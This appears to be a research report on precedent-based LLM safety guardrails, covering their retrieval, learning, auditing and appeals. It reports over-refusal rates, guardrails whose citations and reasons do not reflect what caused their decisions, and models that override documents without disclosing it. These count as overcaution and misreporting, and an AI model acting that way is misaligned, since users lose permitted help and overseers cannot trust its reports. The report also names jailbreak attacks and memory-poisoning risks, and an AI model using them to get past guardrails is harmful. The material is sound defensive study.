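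A cell is closer to a rule drawn from two cases than to a precedent. It doesn't contain the original requests, so a reviewer can't tell from the cell alone whether its conditions follow from them. An operator could fix this by linking each cell to the full records of both cases.

### How MEMBRANE decides and learns

A new request goes through three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** The system embeds the request and gives each cell the score s = 1 − d/2, where d is the cosine distance. Since d runs from 0 to 2, s runs from 1 down to 0. The system takes the 15 cells with the highest scores.
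2. **Relevance check.** A language model marks each cell "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". It looks for the same strategy and blocking conditions, not just shared words. The system normally drops the cells that don't apply, but if none are left, it passes on the two closest anyway.
3. **Decision.** A language model reads the request with the remaining cells and answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the request clearly meets a cell's condition for a safe action, the model's instructions are to allow it even when other details look dangerous.

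The relevance check resembles distinguishing a precedent in law, but it is slow. On the researchers' hardware, the whole process took 12.9 seconds per chatbot request with the check and 2.3 seconds without it. Performance was only slightly worse without the check.

The system learns after the decision. A verdict on each pair records whether the guardrail let the harmful request through, refused the harmless one or got both right. A language model called the planner then chooses an action:

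- **Create** a cell if no retrieved cell covers the attack.
- **Update** a cell that covers the attack but has imprecise conditions.
- **Delete** a cell that misled the guardrail.
- **Skip** the pair if an existing cell already deals with it.

For the first two actions, a second model writes the text. An ordinary program, the validator, then rejects any cell that has missing fields or is within a cosine distance of 0.15 of an existing cell. It also enforces a limit of 200 cells, so a full store apparently can't add a cell for a new kind of attack until the planner deletes one.

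The validator doesn't test new cells on harmless traffic, and a cell that passes goes live at once, so a badly written one can start blocking ordinary users. A planted cell could do the same, a risk that Choi and colleagues test separately.

### Fewer refusals, but many attacks still succeed

The hardest tests used AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The researchers built the memory from 32 other pairs and then froze it. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did not refuse, even though it only described the actions and didn't carry them out.

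The table shows the three attacks that worked best against MEMBRANE. PAIR and PAP are the rewriting and persuasion attacks described earlier, and AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies from its own past successes. AGrail and GuardAgent are earlier guardrails with a memory. The last column covers all six attacks in the test.

| Guardrail | ASR, PAIR | ASR, PAP | ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
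| None | 98.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| GuardAgent | 10.8% | 35.8% | 24.4% | 52–53% |
| AGrail | 50.0% | 55.7% | 47.2% | 28–32% |
| MEMBRANE | 44.3% | 53.2% | 42.8% | 7–14% |

MEMBRANE did better than AGrail on both measures. GuardAgent stopped many more of these attacks, but it also refused half of the harmless tasks, which makes an agent hardly usable. MEMBRANE's low FRR is an advance, but it can't be an agent's only protection because it lets through about half of the most persuasive attacks.

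The low FRR also depends on the model. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the ASR fell to between 0% and 19.3%, but the system refused 35% to 48% of harmless agent tasks. An operator who upgrades the model therefore has to measure false refusals again, even if the store hasn't changed.

On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful chatbot requests, MEMBRANE's ASR ranged from 0% to 22.3% and its FRR from 2.9% to 6.1%. The harmless requests in this test were easy to recognize as harmless. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample of them looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23. Choi and colleagues also used two outside test sets containing harmless requests that look dangerous. On XSTest, the FRR was 16.0% without the memory and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the memory lowered it from 56.9% to 33.5%. The share of openly harmful XSTest requests that the system blocked hardly changed.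 The memory clearly helps with harmless requests that look dangerous, but refusing a third of those in OR-Bench-Hard is still a lot.

### Learning while an attack is under way

Choi and colleagues also tested whether MEMBRANE could adapt to an attack it had not seen. They built a small memory from five attacks, then sent a stream of requests using the sixth, mixed with an equal number of harmless ones. The system decided on each request before learning from it. A model from a different family supplied the verdicts without access to the correct labels.

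The researchers report F1, but define it differently from the usual combination of precision and recall:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR))

This version doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. It rose clearly on 11 of the 12 streams (the chatbot and the agent had six each). The next table compares the frozen memory with the final stretch of each agent stream.

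| Withheld attack | ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42.0% → 23.2% | 4.0% → 10.7% |
| PAP | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| TAP, which searches a tree of rewrites | 27.8% → 14.3% | 9.1% → 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM, which hides requests in code, tables or text to complete | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |
| FlipAttack, which reverses letters or words | 33.0% → 6.5% | 8.0% → 17.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 53.4% → 39.9% | 4.5% → 9.4% |

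The FRR rose on every agent stream and on five of the six chatbot streams, where the increases were under three points. So pairing slows but doesn't stop the drift towards refusal. The researchers attribute the rise to the system starting with a small, permissive memory and moving towards the balance it reaches with a fuller one. That is plausible, since the final rates are only slightly above those in the main test. But each agent stream ended after 176 pairs, and the results don't show whether the FRR would have levelled off.

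The benchmark also supplied the harmless request in each pair. Real jailbreaks don't come with a harmless counterpart, so the operator has to find or write one.

On the chatbot streams, a version of the same model fine-tuned on the starting examples let through fewer of the withheld attacks than MEMBRANE (an average of 0.9%, compared with 12.7%) but refused more harmless requests (17.5% to 20.4%, compared with 3.6% to 5.4%). On OR-Bench-Hard, it refused 94.1% of requests. Fine-tuning caused few extra refusals in RapidResponseBench, which had few harmless requests of this kind.

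### Where the harmless half comes from

Removing paired learning from MEMBRANE raised the FRR from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. The stricter memory was no safer, since the ASR also rose by about three points on each benchmark.

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *SafeHarbor*, a system that stores each prohibition with an exemption. To create each pair, it takes a harmful agent task, retrieves the three most similar harmless tasks from a large collection, and has a language model write both rules. Removing the exemptions raised the refusal rate on AgentHarm from 9.1% to 25.0% for harmless tasks and from 89.2% to 94.3% for harmful ones, so here the exemptions did let some attacks through.

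When a jailbreak arrives without a harmless counterpart, SafeHarbor's method suggests that an operator can complete the pair by searching reviewed, allowed traffic for the closest harmless requests. *FORK* (2026) similarly uses harmless tasks that went through normally as counterexamples to overly broad security rules. If a search finds nothing close, a model can write the missing request, but a person should confirm that it is harmless and close enough to the jailbreak to be useful.

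### Testing a revision before it takes effect

MEMBRANE's validator checks the form of an entry. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, test what a revision does. SHE revises an agent's instructions, safety rules, safety memory and tool permissions, and keeps a revision only if

S(new) > S(old) and U(new) ≥ U(old)

where S is a safety score and U a usefulness score on a set of test tasks. SHE records rejected revisions with the reason, so that the model proposing changes doesn't repeat them. On separate tasks, 20 rounds of revision lowered the average ASR from 8.6% to 5.5% and raised usefulness under attack from 33.5% to 47.6%.

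How well the rule works depends on the test tasks. In one of them, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app, and the benchmark counts it as correct to recommend an app without installing it. SHE learned to block the installation. Many users would call that a false refusal, but the usefulness score can't include it if the benchmark treats the request as unsafe.

Checks on new entries can also be too strict. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter rejected all 23 candidate entries and left the memory empty. An operator should track how many correct entries a check rejects, as well as how many bad ones.

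### Duplicates and contradictions

Duplicate cases waste space and can give one incident several votes. But a blocked request and its harmless counterpart may be as similar as two duplicates, so a similarity check on ordinary precedents should compare only cases with the same label. Otherwise, it could delete the case that marks the boundary between blocked and harmless requests.

SafeHarbor merges entries. It starts a new group if a harmful task is far from every existing group. Otherwise, it measures how much the task would change the entropy of the nearest group:

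ΔI = H(C ∪ {z}) − H(C), with H(C) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here C is the group, z is the new task, and pᵢ is member i's share of the total weight, which is larger for members closer to the group's centre. If ΔI is above a threshold, the task gets its own entry; otherwise, a model merges it into the closest existing entry.

Liu and colleagues interpret a large ΔI as a sign of novelty, but the formula seems to give unusual tasks a smaller ΔI. In a group of ten equally weighted members, ignoring any shift in the group's centre, a new task just like the others raises H by 0.14, while one distant enough to get a tenth of each member's weight raises it by only 0.05. The unusual task is therefore more likely to be merged into an existing entry. A plain distance threshold would be easier to check.

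Contradictory entries need reliable dates to show which one is current. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, built a filter that looks for conflicting entries and withholds the older one. When dates were missing, an early version relied on the order of the search results instead. In one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. When dates are missing, the filter now keeps both entries and reports the conflict, and a guardrail could send such a request to a person.

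### When the policy or the model changes

A policy change can make thousands of correct precedents wrong at once. Marking them as outdated isn't enough if the search still returns them. Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems used by AI agents a revoked policy and its replacement. One revoked policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two systems returned both policies and always ranked the revoked policy first. One did this by default, and the other did it after the researchers switched off its filter. The researchers suggest this happened because old policies tended to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours.

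When searches could return revoked policies, nine models chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was outdated. Excluding revoked entries from the search lowered it to zero. The trials tested agents following policies, not guardrails reading precedents, but the same precaution applies to guardrails. When a fraud policy changes, the operator should use the policy field to find every affected case and keep it out of live searches until someone has confirmed or changed its label.

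An operator who changes the embedding model has to re-embed every stored case and reset the thresholds for similarity and duplicates. Re-embedding is impossible if the store has kept only the embeddings. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns a related problem in probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers as input and can stop working as intended when the model changes. Before switching, the operator can run recent requests through both versions and have people review the decisions that differ.

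Expiry dates suit temporary measures, such as the generated variants that protect a system until a fine-tuned guardrail is ready. A review date is safer for other cases because old attacks can return.

### Who may overrule a precedent

When a court overrules a judgment, lawyers can still read the decision and its reasoning in the law reports, but other courts no longer follow it. In MEMBRANE, by contrast, an update overwrites the old cell and a deletion physically removes it, so a log entry might cite a cell that has changed or no longer exists. A store should keep the old version, just as it should keep old labels, but exclude it from live searches.

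MEMBRANE's planner can also delete a cell after one bad decision, which is like letting the lowest court overrule any precedent it found unhelpful. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), by contrast, new attacks and confirmed errors trigger an investigation but never change the live policy automatically. The person or system that proposes a change can't alter labels, approve the proposal or put it into effect.

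A precedent store could follow the same principle. A model could propose deletions, and a person with at least the authority of the original reviewer could approve them. Staff on duty would still need the power to suspend a case at once if it was blocking many harmless requests, with a full review afterwards.

An operator who overrules a precedent also has to decide what to do about earlier decisions that relied on it. Courts usually leave final judgments in place, partly because people need to rely on them. MEMBRANE has no step for reopening decisions, but a guardrail's operator can do so far more easily than a court can, by searching the log for decisions that cited the overruled case and rerunning them without it. Most wrongly refused requests will no longer matter to the user by then. The operator should look first at refusals that led to a lasting penalty, such as a suspended account,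 and at allowed requests that could have caused serious harm.

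## Whether the cited cases explain the decision

An operator who overrules a precedent can search the log for decisions that cited it, but the search will find the affected decisions only if the citations show what the system relied on. Suppose the log entry for a phishing request is "blocked: similar to the bank case". An auditor may want to know whether the system retrieved the bank case, whether it changed the outcome, and whether blocking the request was right.

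An ordinary log records which cases the system retrieved. Someone who knows the policy has to judge the request independently to determine whether the outcome was right, because a system can reach the wrong outcome by following a mislabelled precedent. It is harder to establish whether the cited case changed the outcome, and the claim that these systems are auditable depends on establishing this.

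*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from its training, and then cites a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

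### What a vote can show

In a kNN system, anyone can calculate the effect of each case. If case j leaves the store, the next-nearest case n takes its place, and the weighted vote becomes

p₋ⱼ = (Σ wᵢyᵢ − wⱼyⱼ + wₙyₙ) / (Σ wᵢ − wⱼ + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the case is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The table applies this to the earlier example with five neighbours, where the unsafe share was 0.65 and the system blocked the request. It assumes a threshold of 0.5 and a sixth case, labelled safe, with a similarity of 0.78.

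| Similarity | Label | Unsafe share if removed | Unsafe share if relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Unsafe | 0.31 (allow) | 0.17 (allow) |
| 0.88 | Safe | 0.83 (block) | 0.90 (block) |
| 0.86 | Unsafe | 0.55 (block) | 0.47 (allow) |
| 0.80 | Safe | 0.66 (block) | 0.70 (block) |
| 0.79 | Safe | 0.65 (block) | 0.69 (block) |

The closest case is the only one whose removal changes the decision, so the log should cite that one. Relabelling the case at 0.86 also changes the decision, because it moves a vote from one side to the other.

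Removing one case at a time can be misleading when several cases agree. If all five neighbours were unsafe, removing any one of them would not change the decision, even though together they determined it. The auditor can instead look for the smallest group of cases whose removal changes the decision.

The calculation takes the similarity scores as given, so it can't show whether the embedding model placed the request near the bank case because their intents are similar or because both texts mention a bank.

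### Class-RAG's citations come after the answer

Chen and colleagues write that Class-RAG's retrieved examples and explanations make its decisions interpretable. But in use the model stops after its label, and even in training the citation and reasoning came second. Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. The probability of a complete answer is therefore

P(y, c, r | x, D) = P(y | x, D) × P(c | x, D, y) × P(r | x, D, y, c)

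where x is the request, D the retrieved cases, y the label, c the citation and r the reasoning. The citation depends on the label, but the label can't depend on the citation. An auditor could let the model continue past the label to get a citation, but this would be a reconstruction, written to fit an answer the model had already given.

The training data encourages this, because Llama-3-70B wrote the training citations to justify labels it had already received. For the earlier prompt about a surgeon guiding a scalpel, the citation is "Unsafe Example 1", and the reasoning is that describing surgery may "trigger or glorify self-harm behaviors". The reasoning doesn't mention the almost identical case labelled safe.

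The list of retrieved cases doesn't show whether they explain the decision either. Class-RAG always retrieves two safe and two unsafe cases, so every decision has two cases in its favour and two against. The model also blocked most harmful prompts even when Chen and colleagues reversed the stored labels, so it often didn't need the unsafe cases cited for those decisions.

### Tests an auditor can run

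For a model that reads cases, an auditor can change the cited case and run the decision again.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a changed decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the cited case out of the prompt | The decision needed this case |
| Label flip | Reverses its label and removes its explanation | The model followed the recorded outcome |
| Replacement | Swaps in an irrelevant case with the same label | The content of the case mattered, not just its label |

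Replacing a retrieved case suits Class-RAG better than removing one. Removal would leave two cases on one side and one on the other, and the model could then respond to that imbalance instead of to the missing case.

Over n decisions, the rate of change is

C = (1/n) Σ 1[F(xᵢ, D′ᵢ) ≠ F(xᵢ, Dᵢ)]

where F is the guardrail, Dᵢ the original set of cases for request xᵢ, and D′ᵢ the altered set. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor then makes the same change to a retrieved case that the system did not cite, and subtracts:

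Faithfulness effect = C(cited) − C(uncited)

Suppose removing the cited case changes 120 of 1,000 decisions, and removing a retrieved but uncited one changes 50 (both figures are invented). The effect is 12% − 5%, or 7 percentage points. If it were close to zero, the citations would be no better than random picks from the retrieved cases at identifying which cases influence decisions.

A low rate of change can also mean that several cases supported the same outcome. Removing all the cases on one side helps check this, and removing every case shows how much the store matters. Recording the model's score as well as its decision reveals effects too small to change the decision.

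A language model can make different decisions when given the same prompt more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this instead of relying on a single run. An auditor should run each version of the prompt several times and report how often the decision changes when the prompt is unaltered.

Auditors can test parts of the request in the same way. The guardrail ARBITER (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*) lists the words that led it to classify a request as unsafe, so an auditor can delete those words and see whether the decision changes. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's decisions do depend on the words it lists, and that other guardrails that write out their reasoning generally come without such an analysis.

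### Evidence on citations

Most research on faithful citations concerns question answering. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model designed to answer with citations. They added a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to another document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

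*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with better controls. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

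Citations moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, presumably because the reward didn't depend on the citation.

The experiment also shows why the comparison with an unaltered case matters. When the researchers added the words to a document the model had already cited for another statement, the model cited that document somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. It had cited all of these documents before the change, so the edit reduced citations. Without that comparison, the high rate would look like a large effect of adding the words.

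Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read their main result. The model may have cited the altered passage as a clumsy way of following its instructions, which were to use only the supplied passages. After the edit, that passage did contain the words of the answer.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and found that its citations rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same person or thing appears in both texts. A guardrail that relies on the same cues might cite a stored case just because it mentions the same bank as the request, even if the decision depended on something else. All of these models were answering factual questions, so the rates may differ for guardrails, but a citation needs testing before anyone relies on it.

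### Evidence on written reasons

Other studies test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who logs only the final explanation may therefore miss many acknowledgements that appear in the working notes.

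These figures depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is

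NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the accuracy of the predictions and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they didn't help. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so the explanations eliminated about a tenth to a third of the errors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that a model making such predictions can bypass the explanation, which makes the score harder to interpret.

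For 5% to 15% of explanations, every model that read the explanation predicted the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. An auditor could test a guardrail's reasons in the same way, by adding a training purpose to a phishing request, or removing one, and checking whether the reasons help predict the guardrail's new decision.

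A guardrail's training may also lead it to reject its precedents, with or without stating this in its reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to documents they were given. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's responses to one type of document, the model argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by overriding the document without mentioning this in its reasoning. A reviewer can answer a guardrail's objection to a precedent only if the objection appears in the log.

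A guardrail that writes its reasons before its label may not follow them. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) describes guardrails that recognise a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, or block a request after giving reasons to allow it. An operator can find these contradictions by comparing the reasons with the label. A wrong label is harder to notice when the reasons support it. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail that produces a separate rationale for auditors, and includes an example in which the rationale supports an incorrect "unharmful" label.

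Developers of the leading models publish little that would help an operator choose a model. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), none of these developers reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently.

### The cost of written reasoning

If written reasoning made guardrails more accurate, an operator would get explanations as a by-product. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether it improves accuracy by training the same models on the same 127,465 examples, with and without the reasoning. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

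| Model | With reasoning | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard (395 million parameters) | – | 82.90 |

Removing the reasoning didn't lower accuracy on Llama and raised it on T5, an older and smaller model. LeanGuard, a classifier that Na trained on labels alone, did slightly better than a released reasoning guardrail with about three times as many parameters, and used roughly a hundredth of the compute. With false refusals held to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%. The two are different kinds of model, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

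Na argues that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision the model has already made. When the model regenerated its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. This alone is weak evidence, since sound reasoning would also reach the same answer each time. The stronger evidence is that a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers could already detect the verdict near the start of the reasoning, with about the same confidence as at the end.

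The reasoning models that Na evaluated had at most 3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks mostly required a single judgement. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several steps or interacting rules. Precedents also seem most useful for those policies. LeanGuard doesn't retrieve cases, so the study can't show whether reasoning helps a model compare them.

Still, explanations may not improve accuracy enough to justify writing them. Na suggests writing a rationale only when an audit requires one. LeanGuard can't write text, so another model would have to write the rationale. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

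Systems that use precedents can instead run removal tests, which take less computation. Removing each of Class-RAG's four cases in turn takes four more runs, each producing a single token, and the operator needs to do this only for decisions under review. The results show which cases the decision depended on, though they don't read like an explanation.

### Precedents as explanations in AI and law

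Legal AI programs explained outcomes with precedents long before language models could. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* describes how arguments proceed in CATO, one such program. One side cites the precedent that shares the most factors with the new case, the other distinguishes that precedent or offers a counterexample, and the first side replies.

Suppose a company accuses a rival of bribing an employee to get a trade secret, and cites a case in which a defendant used deception. The rival objects that nobody deceived anyone this time. The company can reply that bribery and deception are both improper ways to get information, so the difference doesn't matter.

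Some researchers have proposed running a program like this alongside a machine-learning system to explain its predictions. The program would produce a reasonable legal argument for the outcome, but that argument would not have influenced the prediction. An operator who attached such a program to a guardrail would give users a justification they could dispute, but would not show them what caused the decision.

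The arguments can also be hard to follow. The program may list several replies to each objection without showing which one succeeded, so readers have to use their own knowledge of the law to work this out. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* recommends grouping the factors by issue, such as whether the information was secret and whether the defendant obtained it improperly. The explanation can then leave out anything the two sides don't dispute. For a phishing request, the issues might be how usable the email is and whether the user has a legitimate purpose.

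Another approach calculates the decision from the argument itself. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) studies a method that starts with a default outcome, which past cases can overturn. A past case is relevant only if all its features are present in the new case, and a more specific case can override a less specific one with the opposite outcome.

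Suppose the system allows requests by default, and its store contains the earlier training case and a blocked case whose only feature is "phishing". A new request for a phishing email for staff training, with warning notes, matches both cases. The blocked case overrides the default, but the training case is more specific and overrides the blocked case, so the system allows the request. Without the warning notes, the request would not match the training case, and the system would block it. The explanation consists of the same steps the system used to reach its decision.

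This method was about as accurate as decision trees, which classify cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. It scored 66.3% in predicting whether defendants would reoffend, compared with 67.5% for the decision tree, and at best matched the tree's 99.6% on invented welfare claims. Both datasets were already tables of facts, but a guardrail would first need a language model to extract the features from a request, and that step would be as hard to explain as before.

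### What a replay needs

To repeat a decision, an auditor needs everything that could have affected it.

| Log field | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact request, and any condensed or decoded version | The system may have embedded a different text from the one the user typed |
| Store version | Moderators may since have added, relabelled or withdrawn cases |
| Embedding model and search settings | Another model or search method may find different cases |
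| Retrieved cases, with their text, labels and similarity scores | The auditor can test the decision without repeating the search |
| The full prompt, including the order of the cases | A different order or wording may change the model's answer |
| Guardrail model version and sampling settings | An updated model may decide differently on the same prompt |
| Score, threshold and decision | The auditor can see how close the decision was |

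A voting system has no prompt, but its log needs k and the temperature T.

The auditor should replay the decision in two stages, first giving the logged prompt to the same version of the model to see whether it makes the same decision, then repeating the search on the old version of the case store. If the model makes the same decision but the search returns different cases, the problem is in retrieval.

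A replay may become impossible if another company hosts the model and withdraws the old version. An operator that expects audits should therefore use a model whose weights it can keep. The log contains users' private requests, so the operator has to limit who can read it and how long to keep it.

### Errors that appear only across many decisions

Replaying one refusal can't show whether a guardrail refuses some groups of users more often than others. Each refusal might cite a relevant precedent and look reasonable by itself. The auditor has to compare error rates between groups over many requests, counting errors against labels from people who haven't seen the guardrail's decisions.

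Detecting a difference in wrongful refusal rates between languages takes a fairly large sample. Suppose a guardrail wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests in one language and 8% in another. An auditor needs about 1,050 harmless requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Decisions that depend on the same precedent are also not independent. If one mislabelled case causes 40 refusals, the auditor has found a single error in the store. Khan and Bhuyan handled a similar problem by grouping the statements in each answer when they calculated the uncertainty of their results. An auditor can group decisions by the case that changed the outcome, and can then also see which precedents cause the most wrongful refusals.

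## How a user can contest a decision

A user who has just received a refusal cares about that one decision, whereas an auditor looks for errors across thousands. If the guardrail gives no reason, the user can say little except that the refusal was a mistake. A cited precedent lets the user argue more specifically, in four ways.

### Four grounds of appeal

Suppose a security trainer types the earlier request, "Write me a sample phishing email", and the guardrail blocks it because it resembles the bank case.

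The trainer could argue that the bank case has the wrong label. Perhaps the bank's own fraud team made that request to show customers what to look out for, and the moderators should have allowed it. An outsider would rarely know this, so most users appealing on this ground would have to argue that the recorded reason doesn't justify the label. Even after a moderator corrects the label, a guardrail like Class-RAG may keep blocking the trainer's request, so the reviewer needs the power to allow it directly.

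A better argument is that the bank case is relevantly different because that email was ready to send and had a real target, and neither is part of the trainer's request. A reviewer can check this against the log. The trainer might add that the email is for a staff course, but this wasn't in the original request, so the guardrail could not have used it. If the reviewer allows the request because of the course, the new case has to include the course. Otherwise the store will contain the request alone, labelled "allowed", and the next person to type it may get a phishing email without saying what it is for.

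The guardrail may also have missed a relevant case, or found one and not counted it. With k = 1, only the nearest case counts, and the training case missed being the nearest by 0.02. A lawyer can look for helpful precedents in published judgments, but the trainer can't search a private store, so the reviewer has to do it, using an exact search and retrieving more neighbours. Even then, the reviewer would still have to decide the appeal, because the user in the training case asked for notes on the warning signs and the trainer didn't.

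Lastly, the policy may have changed. The moderators decided the bank case under version 3 of the fraud policy. If version 4 allows sample emails that name no real company, the old case is a poor guide to the trainer's request. For a refusal, the reviewer should apply the current version, because the trainer still wants the email. If the decision led to a penalty, such as a suspended account, it would be fairer to apply the version in force when the trainer made the request, unless the new one is more lenient.

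| Ground | What the user needs to see | Who should decide | Change to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A description of the cited case, its label and the reason | A second reviewer with at least the first one's authority | Correct the label, keeping the old one and its dates |
| Relevant difference | The features that counted against the request | A moderator who can check the user's facts | Leave the cited case alone and add a new one |
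| Closer case missed | The nearest case with the opposite outcome | A moderator, after a wider search | Repair the index or the search settings |
| Changed policy | The cited case's date and policy version | The policy team | Keep cases under the old rule out of live searches until someone has reviewed them |

The trainer may also suspect that the bank case did not affect the refusal. A reviewer can test this by replaying the logged decision without that case.

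### What a successful appeal should change

When a reviewer corrects a case's label, the operator should search the log as it would for an overruled case, but also include decisions that retrieved the case and cited a different one. As an invented example, suppose the bank case was retrieved in 400 earlier decisions, and rerunning them with the correct label changes 60, of which 55 were single refusals and five contributed to account suspensions. The operator should reopen those five without waiting for the users to complain. The other 55 users need only a short notice that they can try again.

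When an appeal succeeds because of a relevant difference, the bank case is still right, and earlier decisions that relied on it stand unless they share that difference. The operator can look for those that do by searching the log for refused requests close to the new case.

The operator should also record failed appeals. If a second reviewer upholds the label on the bank case, the operator should note this in the existing case record, not in a separate case, so that later reviewers can see that the label was challenged and upheld. The operator should not add or relabel a case on a user's word alone, because an attacker could file a fake appeal to plant a case.

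Appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because a user who obtains a working phishing email has no reason to appeal. On a social network, other people can report a harmful post, but a chatbot conversation is usually private. If appeals were the only source of corrections, the store of past cases would therefore become more permissive over time. The operator can balance this by having reviewers check a random sample of allowed requests.

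### Rights to reasons and complaints in European law

The European Union has given users some of these rights, mainly with social networks and lenders in mind. Article 17 of its *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires any hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content, payments, account or use of the service because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. Platforms also submit this statement to the EU's public database. The user's copy must explain how to seek redress.

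Article 17 doesn't mention past cases, so a platform that moderates by precedent could name the rule and leave out the precedent. But the statement of reasons must also be specific enough for the user to use the available redress effectively. That requirement is a good argument for disclosing any precedent that decided the outcome.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, which can't be fully automated. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, but that body can't impose a binding settlement. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

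The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a wider range of companies but fewer decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision under the exceptions for contracts or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their view and contest the outcome.

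The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules in two credit-scoring cases. In the first, SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same logic, a company that supplies a guardrail might be making the decision if the chatbot's operator always follows the guardrail's score and the effect on the user is serious enough.

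The second case is more useful for designing explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the assessment had used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but the Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

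A list of similarity scores would probably fail this standard for the same reason an algorithm does. A comparison of precedents could do better, because the trainer would learn more from "we blocked this because it could be used in a real attack, but we have allowed examples with notes on the warning signs". Before giving this explanation, the operator would have to check that adding such notes changes the guardrail's decision.

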